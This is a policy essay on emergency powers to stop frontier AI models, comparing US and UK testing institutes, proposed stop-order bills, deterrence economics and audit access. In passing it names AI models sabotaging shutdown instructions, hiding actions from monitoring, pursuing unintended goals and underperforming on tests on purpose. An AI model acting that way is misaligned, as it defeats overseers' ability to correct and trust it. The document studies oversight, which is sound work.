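On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House. Stan calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

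OpenAI went along with the request but said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The request apparently had no binding order behind it, but it didn't need one because OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best product off the market. Semafor similarly calls the reviews under the June executive order on early government access to models "nominally voluntary".

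The public knows even less about this decision than about the one on Fable 5. The stated worry was that a capable model could be misused, but critics asked how officials chose the trusted partners. Transformer reports that CAISI again played only a peripheral part in both the delay and the approval. A request also leaves the developer little to challenge, because legally the developer agreed to it.

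### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year, with $10 million coming from Congress and $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. That works out to a little under $90 million, and somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. The extra money could pay for better salaries or more computing power for tests.

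CAISI has talented staff. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Its leadership has been less stable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of CAISI.

Both institutes depend on developers for access. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements, although in May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing those with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic says that the US government and AISI both helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. But OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but developers and ministers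 looking for evidence of what government testing achieves will find it in the British institute's work.

Neither institute can order a developer to do anything. AISI can examine a model and tell the developer, the government and the public what it found, but it can't keep the model off the market. It does have more influence inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. If it found something alarming, the right officials would probably hear quickly. They would still need a separate legal power to act, and the developer could refuse access to its next model.

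Keeping testers separate from the power to stop a model has some advantages. Developers may share unfinished models more freely with people who can't ban them, and testers who don't make the final decision face less pressure to justify it. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to have research centres assess models while agencies decide rests on similar reasoning. The arrangement works only if the agency is required to consider the assessment, and in June nobody was required to do so.

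In late June, a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Lawmakers wanted to go further, but a House procedural rule blocked their amendments. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors. Had either been law in June, CAISI would have been harder to sideline, but the decision on Fable 5 could still have gone the same way, because neither, as Transformer describes them, would give CAISI's findings legal weight in a decision to stop a model.

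### The proposed stop orders

At least four proposals would create an emergency power to stop a model. The most detailed is section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). California's proposal is in a state report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains a bill that would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. The newest federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as an outline, which Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes for corporate risk officers.

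| | California report | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control | imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | a listed loss-of-control incident, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | "serious and immediate danger" |
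| Evidence | "compelling" | preliminary determination at first, written finding later | determination that an incident has occurred | not given |
| Who decides | state officials | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | not given |
| Court review | after the order takes effect | generally only once the order is final | not given | not given |
| Staff or money | no figure announced | new Under Secretary, no section on funding | not given | not given |
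| Status | recommendation, November 2026 | introduced July 2026 | introduced July 2026 | outline, November 2026 |

None of these powers is law. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) surveyed the federal bills in September and described action before the midterm elections as unlikely. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters.

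The federal triggers require officials to know very different things. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials mostly have to establish that something has happened, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from monitoring. Another of the bill's triggers is models pursuing a goal their developer never intended, and the Hugging Face hack in July could well count. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to predict an imminent catastrophe. The same break-in might not meet that test unless they could show how a similar one would kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars in damage.

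A trigger based on past events is easier to prove but can come too late, and some of the listed events are minor. For example, models fairly often pursue goals their developers didn't intend, in small ways. The AI Kill Switch Act partly deals with this by requiring a proportionate response. Officials could start by disabling one capability or reducing the model's computing power. The developer would carry out the order, and officials could check compliance through audits and on-site inspections.

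Under California's report, officials would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, withdraw the order once the danger passed, and have the Office of Emergency Services investigate afterwards. Developers would have to show in advance that they can shut their models down. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

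Much of the evidence in California would come from licensed private auditors, who would send regulators unredacted findings. Those findings could be better evidence than a tip from a competitor or partner. But someone in the state government would still have to read a technical finding on the day it arrived and decide whether the evidence was compelling. Neither the announcement nor the press accounts specify who would employ that person.

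### How an order under the FRONTIER Act would work

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, sale or internal use, whereas the EU's measures concern only the market. The section also covers later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs, so a developer couldn't escape an order by training a close copy.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer should normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time. In the order, the Secretary must state which model it covers, why the model is dangerous and what would end the restriction. Congress must receive a copy within three days.

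The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary picks any hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the same department reviews its own order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the ban, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

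Courts generally can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. A federal district court in Washington can then overturn the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the ban stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar ban could have begun and ended before a judge could review it. But Anthropic would have received the government's evidence at a hearing and known from the start what it had to fix. Commerce would also have had to claim a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which would have been hard if the evidence was an exploit that Claude Haiku 4.5 could write.

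The link between the Secretary and the testers is still weak. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement, and section 8 doesn't mention CAISI. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so the Secretary can avoid the requirement by not publishing any. This creates a poor incentive for the department, which stopped its own testers from publishing in June.

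The bill would make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could have a court strike down an export-control order issued on that ground. But an official could say the order rested on another ground, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. The June directive was so vague that a court might have struggled to tell which ground it rested on.

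A federal stop power wouldn't necessarily replace California's. The July text bars states from placing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it doesn't list emergency shutdowns. So California might keep its stop order but lose its compulsory audits, leaving it with less evidence for deciding when to use the order. An updated version described in November would instead set a federal minimum for state laws. It would also create an Office of AI Security, though Bureau of AI's summary of the update mentions no budget for it.

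### Can an emergency wait for proof?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the president can now remove a model from the market on a whim. It says a company has no practical way to appeal, because the government has no set criteria to meet and needn't publish its reasons. A president could therefore punish a developer for a model that seems "too woke" or for failing to cooperate. Cato cites Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, who said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato goes too far in saying that a company has no way to turn to the courts. A company can sue without knowing the government's reasons, though it would have trouble showing that they were wrong.

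The counterargument is that a full inquiry takes weeks, while a model that is helping with an attack or escaping its developer's control can do its damage in hours. Officials will therefore sometimes have to act on weak evidence. Suppose halting a model for a week costs its developer and customers $100 million, and the feared attack would cause $1 billion in damage. The halt is worth its cost if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing the attack, which is far below what most people would call proof.

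This reasoning supports quick action but also shows why testers are needed. The decision should depend on the chance that the halt prevents the attack. If attackers can do the same thing with five other models, that chance may be close to zero even when an attack is likely. Anthropic made essentially this point about Fable 5. An official who can't judge whether it is true can't tell whether an order to halt would help prevent an attack or only cost money.

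A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, would make the Commerce Department ask a federal court in Washington before suspending any model. Judges can decide urgent requests within hours, so this wouldn't necessarily prevent emergency action. But the department would need a case ready that day, and a small technical staff could struggle to prepare one if the developer contested the facts. Anthropic is also the company that such a rule would have helped most in June, and its bill would override some state rules on audits and incident reports.

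The FRONTIER Act puts speed ahead of judicial review, which seems reasonable in a real emergency, but 45 days is a long time to wait for a judge. On a literal reading, its exception for constitutional claims covers only challenges to the law itself or to the Secretary's authority. A developer that thought a particular order punished its speech, the abuse Cato fears most, might have to wait for the final order to challenge it.

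Some safeguards would not delay an order. The Secretary could issue it immediately and attach CAISI's assessment, including any disagreement, within a few days. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a ban that expired after 45 days might never become public except through Congress. The Secretary could publish the order and the assessment, with sensitive details removed, once the danger had passed. In June, publishing both would have shown whether CAISI agreed that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to ban.

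## Can a few inspectors deter very large companies?

A few inspectors can deter a very large company if the penalty is big enough to offset the low odds of getting caught. In a calculation with plausible but invented numbers, the EU's maximum fine alone is far too small. Adding the threat of a stop order could be enough, but only if officials found and acted on violations much more often than a thin staff probably would.

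### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary decision about costs and benefits. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Expected utility is the average satisfaction from the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Becker writes it as

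p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, the formula reduces to Y − p × f.

Becker doesn't discuss stop orders, but they cost a company money too, so for AI it helps to split f into two parts. A rule then deters a developer when

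p × (F + S) > G

In this version, p is the chance that the regulator catches and penalises the developer, F is the fine, S is the loss from a stop order, and G is what the developer gains by breaking the rule.

In Becker's model, a small office can make up for catching fewer offenders with larger punishments. If deterrence depends only on p × f, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment and deter just as much for less money, because police and courts are expensive while a larger fine costs little more to collect. In the extreme, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous punishment. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them severely.

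An AI regulator can't go that far, because the law usually caps its fines. Harsh penalties can also lower the chance that anyone imposes them. Becker mentions that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict, and officials may be just as reluctant to issue a stop order.

Deterrence also depends on the developer's attitude to risk. According to Becker, someone who likes risk responds more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty, while someone who dislikes risk does the opposite. In the studies he cites of seven serious crimes, the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. There is no comparable evidence for AI developers. But a company that expects the leader to take most of the market may be willing to gamble, in which case a rare, huge penalty would deter it less than the formula implies.

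### An invented example

Suppose that Tarn has an annual turnover of €30 billion and gains €2 billion by skipping its biology test and launching three weeks early. The maximum EU fine, at 3% of turnover, would be €0.9 billion. A stop order would cost Tarn €5 billion in lost sales and departing customers. These amounts are invented, but the €2 billion gain is not absurd, since three weeks of Tarn's sales would be about €1.7 billion, though much of that revenue would go on costs or arrive later anyway.

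The fine alone cannot deter Tarn. Even if the fine were certain, Tarn would pay €0.9 billion and keep €1.1 billion. In the formula, p would have to exceed 2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 2.2, which is impossible for a probability. With the stop order included, p must exceed 2 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 0.34 to deter Tarn.

We can estimate p by multiplying the chances that the regulator examines the release, detects the skipped test and acts on what it found. Reporting and acting can count as one step when the examiner works for the regulator. If those chances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, p is about 0.10. Tarn's expected loss is then about €0.57 billion, which leaves it €1.4 billion ahead on average.

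| Invented case | Examination | Detection | Action | p | Expected loss | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.10 | €0.57bn | no |
| Examine every release | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | €1.89bn | no, narrowly |
| Detect twice as well | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.19 | €1.13bn | no |
| Examine most releases and detect well | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 | €3.02bn | yes |
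| The same, but officials hesitate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 | €1.13bn | no |

Examining every release would still not quite deter Tarn, because the examiners would miss the skipped test more than half the time. Raising the fine instead isn't realistic, because at the starting odds a fine alone would have to be about €21 billion, or roughly 70% of a year's turnover, to deter Tarn.

A small office can still deter less profitable violations. At the same odds, a €0.9 billion fine is enough if breaking the rule would gain the developer less than about €86 million. That probably covers publishing a summary late or leaving a document incomplete. The office has the most trouble enforcing duties that delay a launch, including many of the important safety tests.

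The formula also assumes that every fine comes with a stop order. If officials stopped the model in only one in ten of the cases they penalised, Tarn's expected loss would fall from €0.57 billion to about €0.13 billion. So if a regulator rarely uses stop orders, they add much less deterrence than the size of the loss they cause would suggest.

### How much work can 36 people do?

If each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit spends half of a 44-week working year on evaluations, the unit has 36 × 0.5 × 44 = 792 person-weeks a year for them. With 40 major releases a year, that is about 20 person-weeks per release, or four people for five weeks. The working time and the number of releases are assumptions. The time per release would halve if there were 80 releases, or if meetings and legal work took up three-quarters of everyone's time.

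In five weeks, four capable people could read Tarn's test records, interview the staff responsible and repeat some of the automated tests. They probably couldn't recruit new volunteers and repeat the biology test. If the Office examined only 12 of the 40 releases, which matches the 0.3 chance in the example, it would have 66 person-weeks for each. That might be enough to repeat the biology test, but developers would have to be unsure which releases the Office would pick, because p would be zero for any developer that could rule out an examination.

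If a contested legal case took 150 person-weeks, it would use up almost a fifth of the unit's annual capacity. Releases also tend to bunch together when companies are competing, and the calculation leaves out models that developers use only internally.

Still, these numbers are far better than those in factory inspection. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, and its state counterparts conducted 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under the rules. At that rate, an average workplace could wait more than a century for a visit. The AI Office, by contrast, sent its August information requests to a little over 30 companies, so it has roughly one evaluator per company.

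Because the Office has so few companies to watch, a small staff can get to know each one's managers, usual tests and promises from last year, and a few good hires can noticeably raise the chance that a company is examined. But more staff won't improve detection if they can't tell a sound test from a poor one, or if the developer shows them only the finished model. Expertise and access may therefore limit the Office before the number of staff does. Ten people with the right skills and full records could plausibly catch more than forty without them.

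### What happened after random inspections in California

Some of the best evidence that inspections change behaviour comes from California, whose workplace regulator chose businesses in dangerous industries at random for inspection from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that inspectors hadn't visited. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years.

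The inspections didn't seem to hurt the companies. About 4.4% of the inspected businesses didn't survive until 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Levine and colleagues also found no detectable effect on jobs, wages or sales.

The study is strong but not quite a randomised trial. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator drew its sample, so they built a comparison group from businesses of similar size in the same industry and region. For that reason, a US Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence "moderate".

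These businesses were also very unlike frontier developers. Each had a single site and, on average, about 34 employees, so an inspector could see much of the workplace in one visit. The study measured how an inspection affects the company that receives it. Levine points out that the method can't measure how the threat of inspection affects everybody, which is what Becker's formula is about.

An inspection's effect on the inspected company may matter more for AI than for factories, because a regulator can realistically visit every large developer. Some of that effect probably doesn't come from fear. Levine suggests that inspections can help by getting a specific problem fixed, giving the employer information or making managers think more about safety.

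How Levine and colleagues measured injuries also matters for AI. They used workers' compensation claims because an inspection doesn't give anyone a new reason to record more of them. They avoided the companies' own injury logs because inspectors often find gaps in these and make employers keep fuller records, so injuries can seem to rise after a visit. In the late 1980s, very large factories more than doubled their reported injury rates after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

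AI has no comparable independent record of near misses. If developers reported twice as many incidents in the year after the first inspections, critics might conclude that enforcement had failed, even if the rise came only from better counting.

### More inspections, but little more compliance

More inspections alone can achieve very little. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants. (This trial was separate from one involving private auditors in the same state.) The regulator had to choose the plants for the extra visits at random. Compliance in that group rose only slightly.

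Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting of the extra inspections, which were random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. It might visit one of those ten times a year, while half of all plants received less than one visit a year. The extra random inspections found fewer extreme violators. Using a model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model because they didn't run a separate trial of extra targeted inspections.

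The Californian inspections were random too, yet they worked, probably in part because the regulator had already limited the sample to hazardous industries. Targeting might still have helped. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied another set of random inspections, by OSHA. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The researchers calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked almost as well, and a regulator can estimate injuries more easily than the effect of an inspection.

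Targeting can't work in quite this way for an AI regulator, because it has too few companies and no injury data to train a prediction on. It still has to choose which models and promises to check. It could look for an unusually short gap between the end of a model's training and its launch, a test that appears in one report but not the next, or a complaint from an employee. Tarn's test was three weeks late when a competitor announced a launch, and an official who knew both facts would have had good reason to ask for the log.

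But the Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. AI regulators will probably know even less at first. Officials who follow only their suspicions will keep missing violations at companies that look well run, so they should reserve part of the budget for random checks. Those checks also show how often the officials' suspicions are wrong, which they can't learn by visiting only the companies they distrust.

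### Publicity as a substitute for inspections

A regulator can get more from each inspection by publishing its findings. In 2009, OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise similar, so Duke University economist Matthew Johnson could compare what happened around them.

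After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, with smaller improvements up to 50 kilometres away. In *Regulation by Shaming*, the published version of the 2017 draft, Johnson (2020) estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much. The draft gave a cautious figure of "at least 40", so the number depends a good deal on the assumptions, but even 40 inspections would be a large effect for one press release.

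The companies apparently feared their workers' reaction. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions but not at all in areas with weak ones. Customers may matter too. A week after OSHA publicised widespread violations at a maker of flavourings, Starbucks stopped buying from it.

Most AI researchers have no union, but the best of them can find another job in days, which may give them similar leverage. Business customers might also leave a developer that had lied about its tests. So there is some reason to expect publicity to work on AI developers, although nobody has tested this. The figure of 210 won't apply to them, because it adds up the improvements at many neighbouring workplaces, and only a few dozen companies build advanced models. Those companies also get so much press coverage already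 that one more bad story may not worry them.

A regulator can publicise a violation only if it has found one and is free to talk about it, which CAISI currently isn't. OSHA's fixed cutoff for publicising fines spared officials from deciding each time whether to embarrass a powerful company. An AI regulator could similarly publish every violation that draws a fine above a set amount, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

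Inspections seem to deter other companies only when they lead to a penalty. Johnson's draft cites Shimshack and Ward's study of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state. Inspections without a fine had no detectable effect on other facilities. If AI developers react the same way, the AI Office's information requests will do little to deter them until one leads to a public penalty.

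### The mine that inspectors kept stopping

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. Inspectors from the federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), had often ordered miners out of parts of the mine. MSHA must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year. Its *Briefing by Department of Labor, Mine Safety and Health Administration on Disaster* reports that inspectors were at Upper Big Branch on 180 days in 2009. They issued 515 citations and orders that year.

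These included 48 withdrawal orders for repeated serious violations that the operator knew or should have known about. Such orders require miners to leave the affected area. The mine received them at nearly 19 times the national average rate. SEJ's *Mine Received 61 Closure Orders Prior To Disaster* reports more than 60 orders closing all or part of the mine in 2009 and 2010. The last order in MSHA's published file is dated 24 March 2010, 12 days before the explosion.

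In the formula, the chance of examination was 1, and inspectors repeatedly acted on violations, but S was small. MSHA could stop work only in the area with the hazard, and only until the operator fixed it. The operator could then resume mining and let the next hazard develop. The fines were also small. They totaled about $1.1 million from January 2009 until the explosion, less than a dollar per ton of coal the mine produced in 2009, and Massey was contesting most of them.

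The same weakness could affect a stop order against an AI developer. Suppose the order against Tarn ended as soon as it had run the biology test. Three weeks off the market might then cost Tarn €2 billion, rather than the earlier €5 billion, which is about what it had gained by skipping the test. To deter Tarn, p would have to exceed 2 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.69, twice the earlier threshold. The real cost might be higher, because existing customers may not come back. But an order that only makes a developer do what it should already have done gives it little reason to do so before someone checks. A fine or a longer restriction for repeated violations would have to provide the remaining deterrence.

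MSHA did have a heavier penalty of this kind. If it found that a mine had a "pattern of violations", it could order miners out of an area for every further serious violation. In 2007 it warned Upper Big Branch that it might face this penalty, and the mine avoided it by cutting its serious violations by more than 30%. Violations rose sharply again in 2009. A computer error stopped MSHA from sending a second warning that October, though the mine cut its violations enough that it would have avoided the penalty again.

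Companies could also delay the penalty by contesting citations, because MSHA counted only violations that had become final. Upper Big Branch contested 97% of its serious citations in 2007. Disputes took more than 500 days on average, and the body that decided them had a backlog of 16,000 cases. MSHA had managed to place only one mine in the country under the heavier regime, and it had to withdraw that decision when one of the violations behind it was not upheld.

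MSHA's briefing was preliminary, and the agency had an obvious interest in blaming the law for what happened. It also proposed seeking court injunctions more often, so it apparently had at least one tool it could have used more. But the delays were real, and AI developers will have better lawyers than most mines. If a regulator can impose its heaviest penalty only after every earlier dispute has ended, a developer may release several generations of models before then.

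### How the mine hid its violations

Even with 180 days of visits in a year, inspectors didn't see the mine as it normally ran. MSHA later found that surface staff warned those underground whenever inspectors arrived, which gave miners time to fix or hide hazards. The company also changed the ventilation in the areas inspectors planned to visit. A court convicted the mine's head of security of lying to investigators about the warnings.

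The company also recorded some hazards in its internal production and maintenance books but left them out of the examination books that inspectors could read. It had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it reported. Miners had a free, anonymous hotline to the regulator, MSHA, but MSHA received no complaints about underground conditions for about four years before the explosion. Witnesses said managers had told miners that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk.

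An AI developer could hide things more easily, because it doesn't have to move air or coal. It could switch a model to safer settings when it recognised an evaluator's account. The EU's power to have a developer stop logging evaluators' work addresses part of this problem. The second set of books also suggests where inspectors should look. Tarn's safety report might seem complete, but a real biology test would also have left records of payments to volunteers, messages arranging the sessions and logs of the volunteers' conversations with the model. An inspector who asked for these would have a good chance of discovering that they didn't exist.

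The miners' silence shows a risk of relying on whistleblowers. Miners could lose pay while a withdrawal order was in force, and the government proposed changing the law so that they wouldn't. AI researchers who own shares in their company face the same conflict with much more money at stake, because a stop order could wipe out a good part of their savings. Legal protection from dismissal may therefore not be enough to get them to report a skipped test.

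### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with the problem of arranged visits by keeping inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. They have offices there, follow daily operations and can enter most areas without warning. The commission moves them to another site after some years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff.

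This arrangement would suit an industry with few companies. Two resident inspectors at each of eight frontier developers would be 16 people, less than half of the AI Office's evaluation unit. Residents at Tarn would have heard that the biology test was three weeks late and could have asked about it on launch day. Having residents on site would raise the chance of examination almost to 1 and make a skipped test much easier to detect. A US federal or state agency would be better placed to do this than the AI Office, which can't enter a model developer's premises, but the agency would first need a law allowing resident inspectors.

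Even with resident inspectors and the power to shut a plant, a regulator can miss a hazard or act too slowly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had developed over years while resident inspectors were at the plant, but they failed to recognise the signs. In late 2001 the commission had prepared an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but officials hesitated and let it run until February.

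Nuclear inspectors also have clearer rules to check against than AI inspectors would. A reactor's operating licence sets numerical limits on pressure, leakage and the like, and specifies what the operator must do if it exceeds them. An AI developer's safety framework may commit the company only to "assess" a risk before release, which makes it hard to tell whether the company has broken that commitment.

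### When a violation is hard to recognise

One press release in Johnson's draft concerned a poultry plant in Georgia that lacked guardrails and used flexible cords where it should have had fixed wiring. A trained inspector can see both faults by walking through the building. An AI evaluator who sees a model do poorly on a biology test might not know whether the model lacked the ability, the testers asked bad questions, or the model did badly on purpose. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether Tarn had broken a promise to test "adequately".

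That uncertainty lowers the chance of detection, and it also means that officials will sometimes penalise a developer that did nothing wrong. If q is the chance of such a mistake, even an honest developer expects to lose q × (F + S). The condition for deterrence then becomes

(p − q) × (F + S) > G

In Tarn's case, p − q has to exceed 0.34 to deter skipping the test. If officials catch half of the developers that skip it (p = 0.5) but also penalise a fifth of those that ran it properly (q = 0.2), the difference is only 0.30. Tarn still does better by skipping the test, even though p alone is well above the original threshold. Tougher enforcement by officials who can't tell which developers ran the test properly would deter almost nobody, because it would raise p and q together.

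If Anthropic was right that competitors' models shared Fable 5's fault, the June order was a mistake of this kind. Other companies could have learned from it to stay on good terms with officials, but they would have learned little about which tests to run.

Regulators can make both kinds of error less often by writing rules that require companies to document what they did. A rule could require Tarn to specify its biology test before training ended, keep dated records of every session and have a named executive sign the results before launch, instead of requiring an adequate test. If Tarn skipped the test, an official with modest technical knowledge could then establish that in a day or two. Such a rule would take little staff time to enforce, but Tarn could satisfy it with an easy test and excellent records. To catch that, the regulator would need someone who can judge how hard the test is.

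## What could auditors see, and who would make the developer fix what they find?

Private auditors could supply the expert judgement that a small regulator lacks, but only if developers show them enough and someone makes the developers act on the findings. US lawmakers have so far done much more to give auditors access than to make developers fix problems. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed auditing proposal in Congress, would let licensed auditors see nearly everything inside the largest AI companies, but it wouldn't clearly require those companies to follow the auditors' recommendations.

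### Five levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deep access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a system inputs and look at its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the system's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and tested it. For auditing a frontier developer, it helps to divide access more finely, into five levels.

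The lowest level of access is querying the finished model as a customer would. One dangerous answer proves that the model can give it, but harmless answers only help estimate how rare harmful ones are. If an auditor sends n randomly chosen prompts and gets no harmful answer, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is roughly 0.05. With 3,000 prompts, that limit is one in a thousand, so a model that receives a million similar requests a day could still give up to a thousand harmful answers daily. The limit also doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

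At the next level, the auditor gets a version of the model without its safeguards, with no refusal training and the filters switched off. She can then test whether a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen could provide useful information about it. A weak filter would hardly matter if the volunteers in Tarn's biology test did no better with this version than without any model. But if they did much better, safety would depend on the filter, and the auditor should spend her time trying to break it.

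Neither level would reveal that Tarn, the hypothetical developer, had skipped its own test. The auditor needs internal records and interviews with staff to find that out. Records can also expose selective reporting. If Tarn ran the test five times with different instructions and published only the most reassuring result, the published number could be accurate but misleading. She might also learn things in interviews that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's decision to end a test that was going badly.

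The fourth level is access to the weights and training systems. The auditor can briefly train the model on examples of a dangerous task, which may bring out an ability that ordinary questions didn't reveal or that the model was concealing. She can compute how small changes to a prompt would change the answer, and use the results, instead of guesswork, to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. She can also check whether the model she tested is the one customers receive. Auditors can find more faults with these methods, but they can't yet prove that a dangerous ability is absent.

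Developers worry that an auditor with this much access could leak or steal the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that she could work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs her methods without showing her the weights.

At the highest level, an evaluator works inside the company continuously, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. The evaluator could watch how staff use a model before release and notice when the records differ from what happened.

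In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They propose the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. So for now, even these advocates of auditing expect auditors to trust some of what a company tells them.

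### Which companies would need an auditor?

The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US law that the House of Representatives sent to two committees in July 2026, would create two kinds of compulsory audit. One is an annual audit of whether a "large" developer has followed its own safety framework. A developer is large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related spending over the past three years.

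A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, management and safeguards were adequate, including for models the company uses only internally.

The audits apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending conditions, so a start-up that spent $10 billion training a model but had almost no revenue wouldn't need either audit, even if the model was dangerous and the company's staff used it every day. The Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

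The IVO requirement would also start late. According to the bill text from the US House of Representatives, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to comply after the first IVO with room for a client got its licence. If the Under Secretary used all 180 days, the requirement would begin about a year and a half after the bill became law at the earliest. It would begin later if suitable applicants were slow to appear, and never if none qualified.

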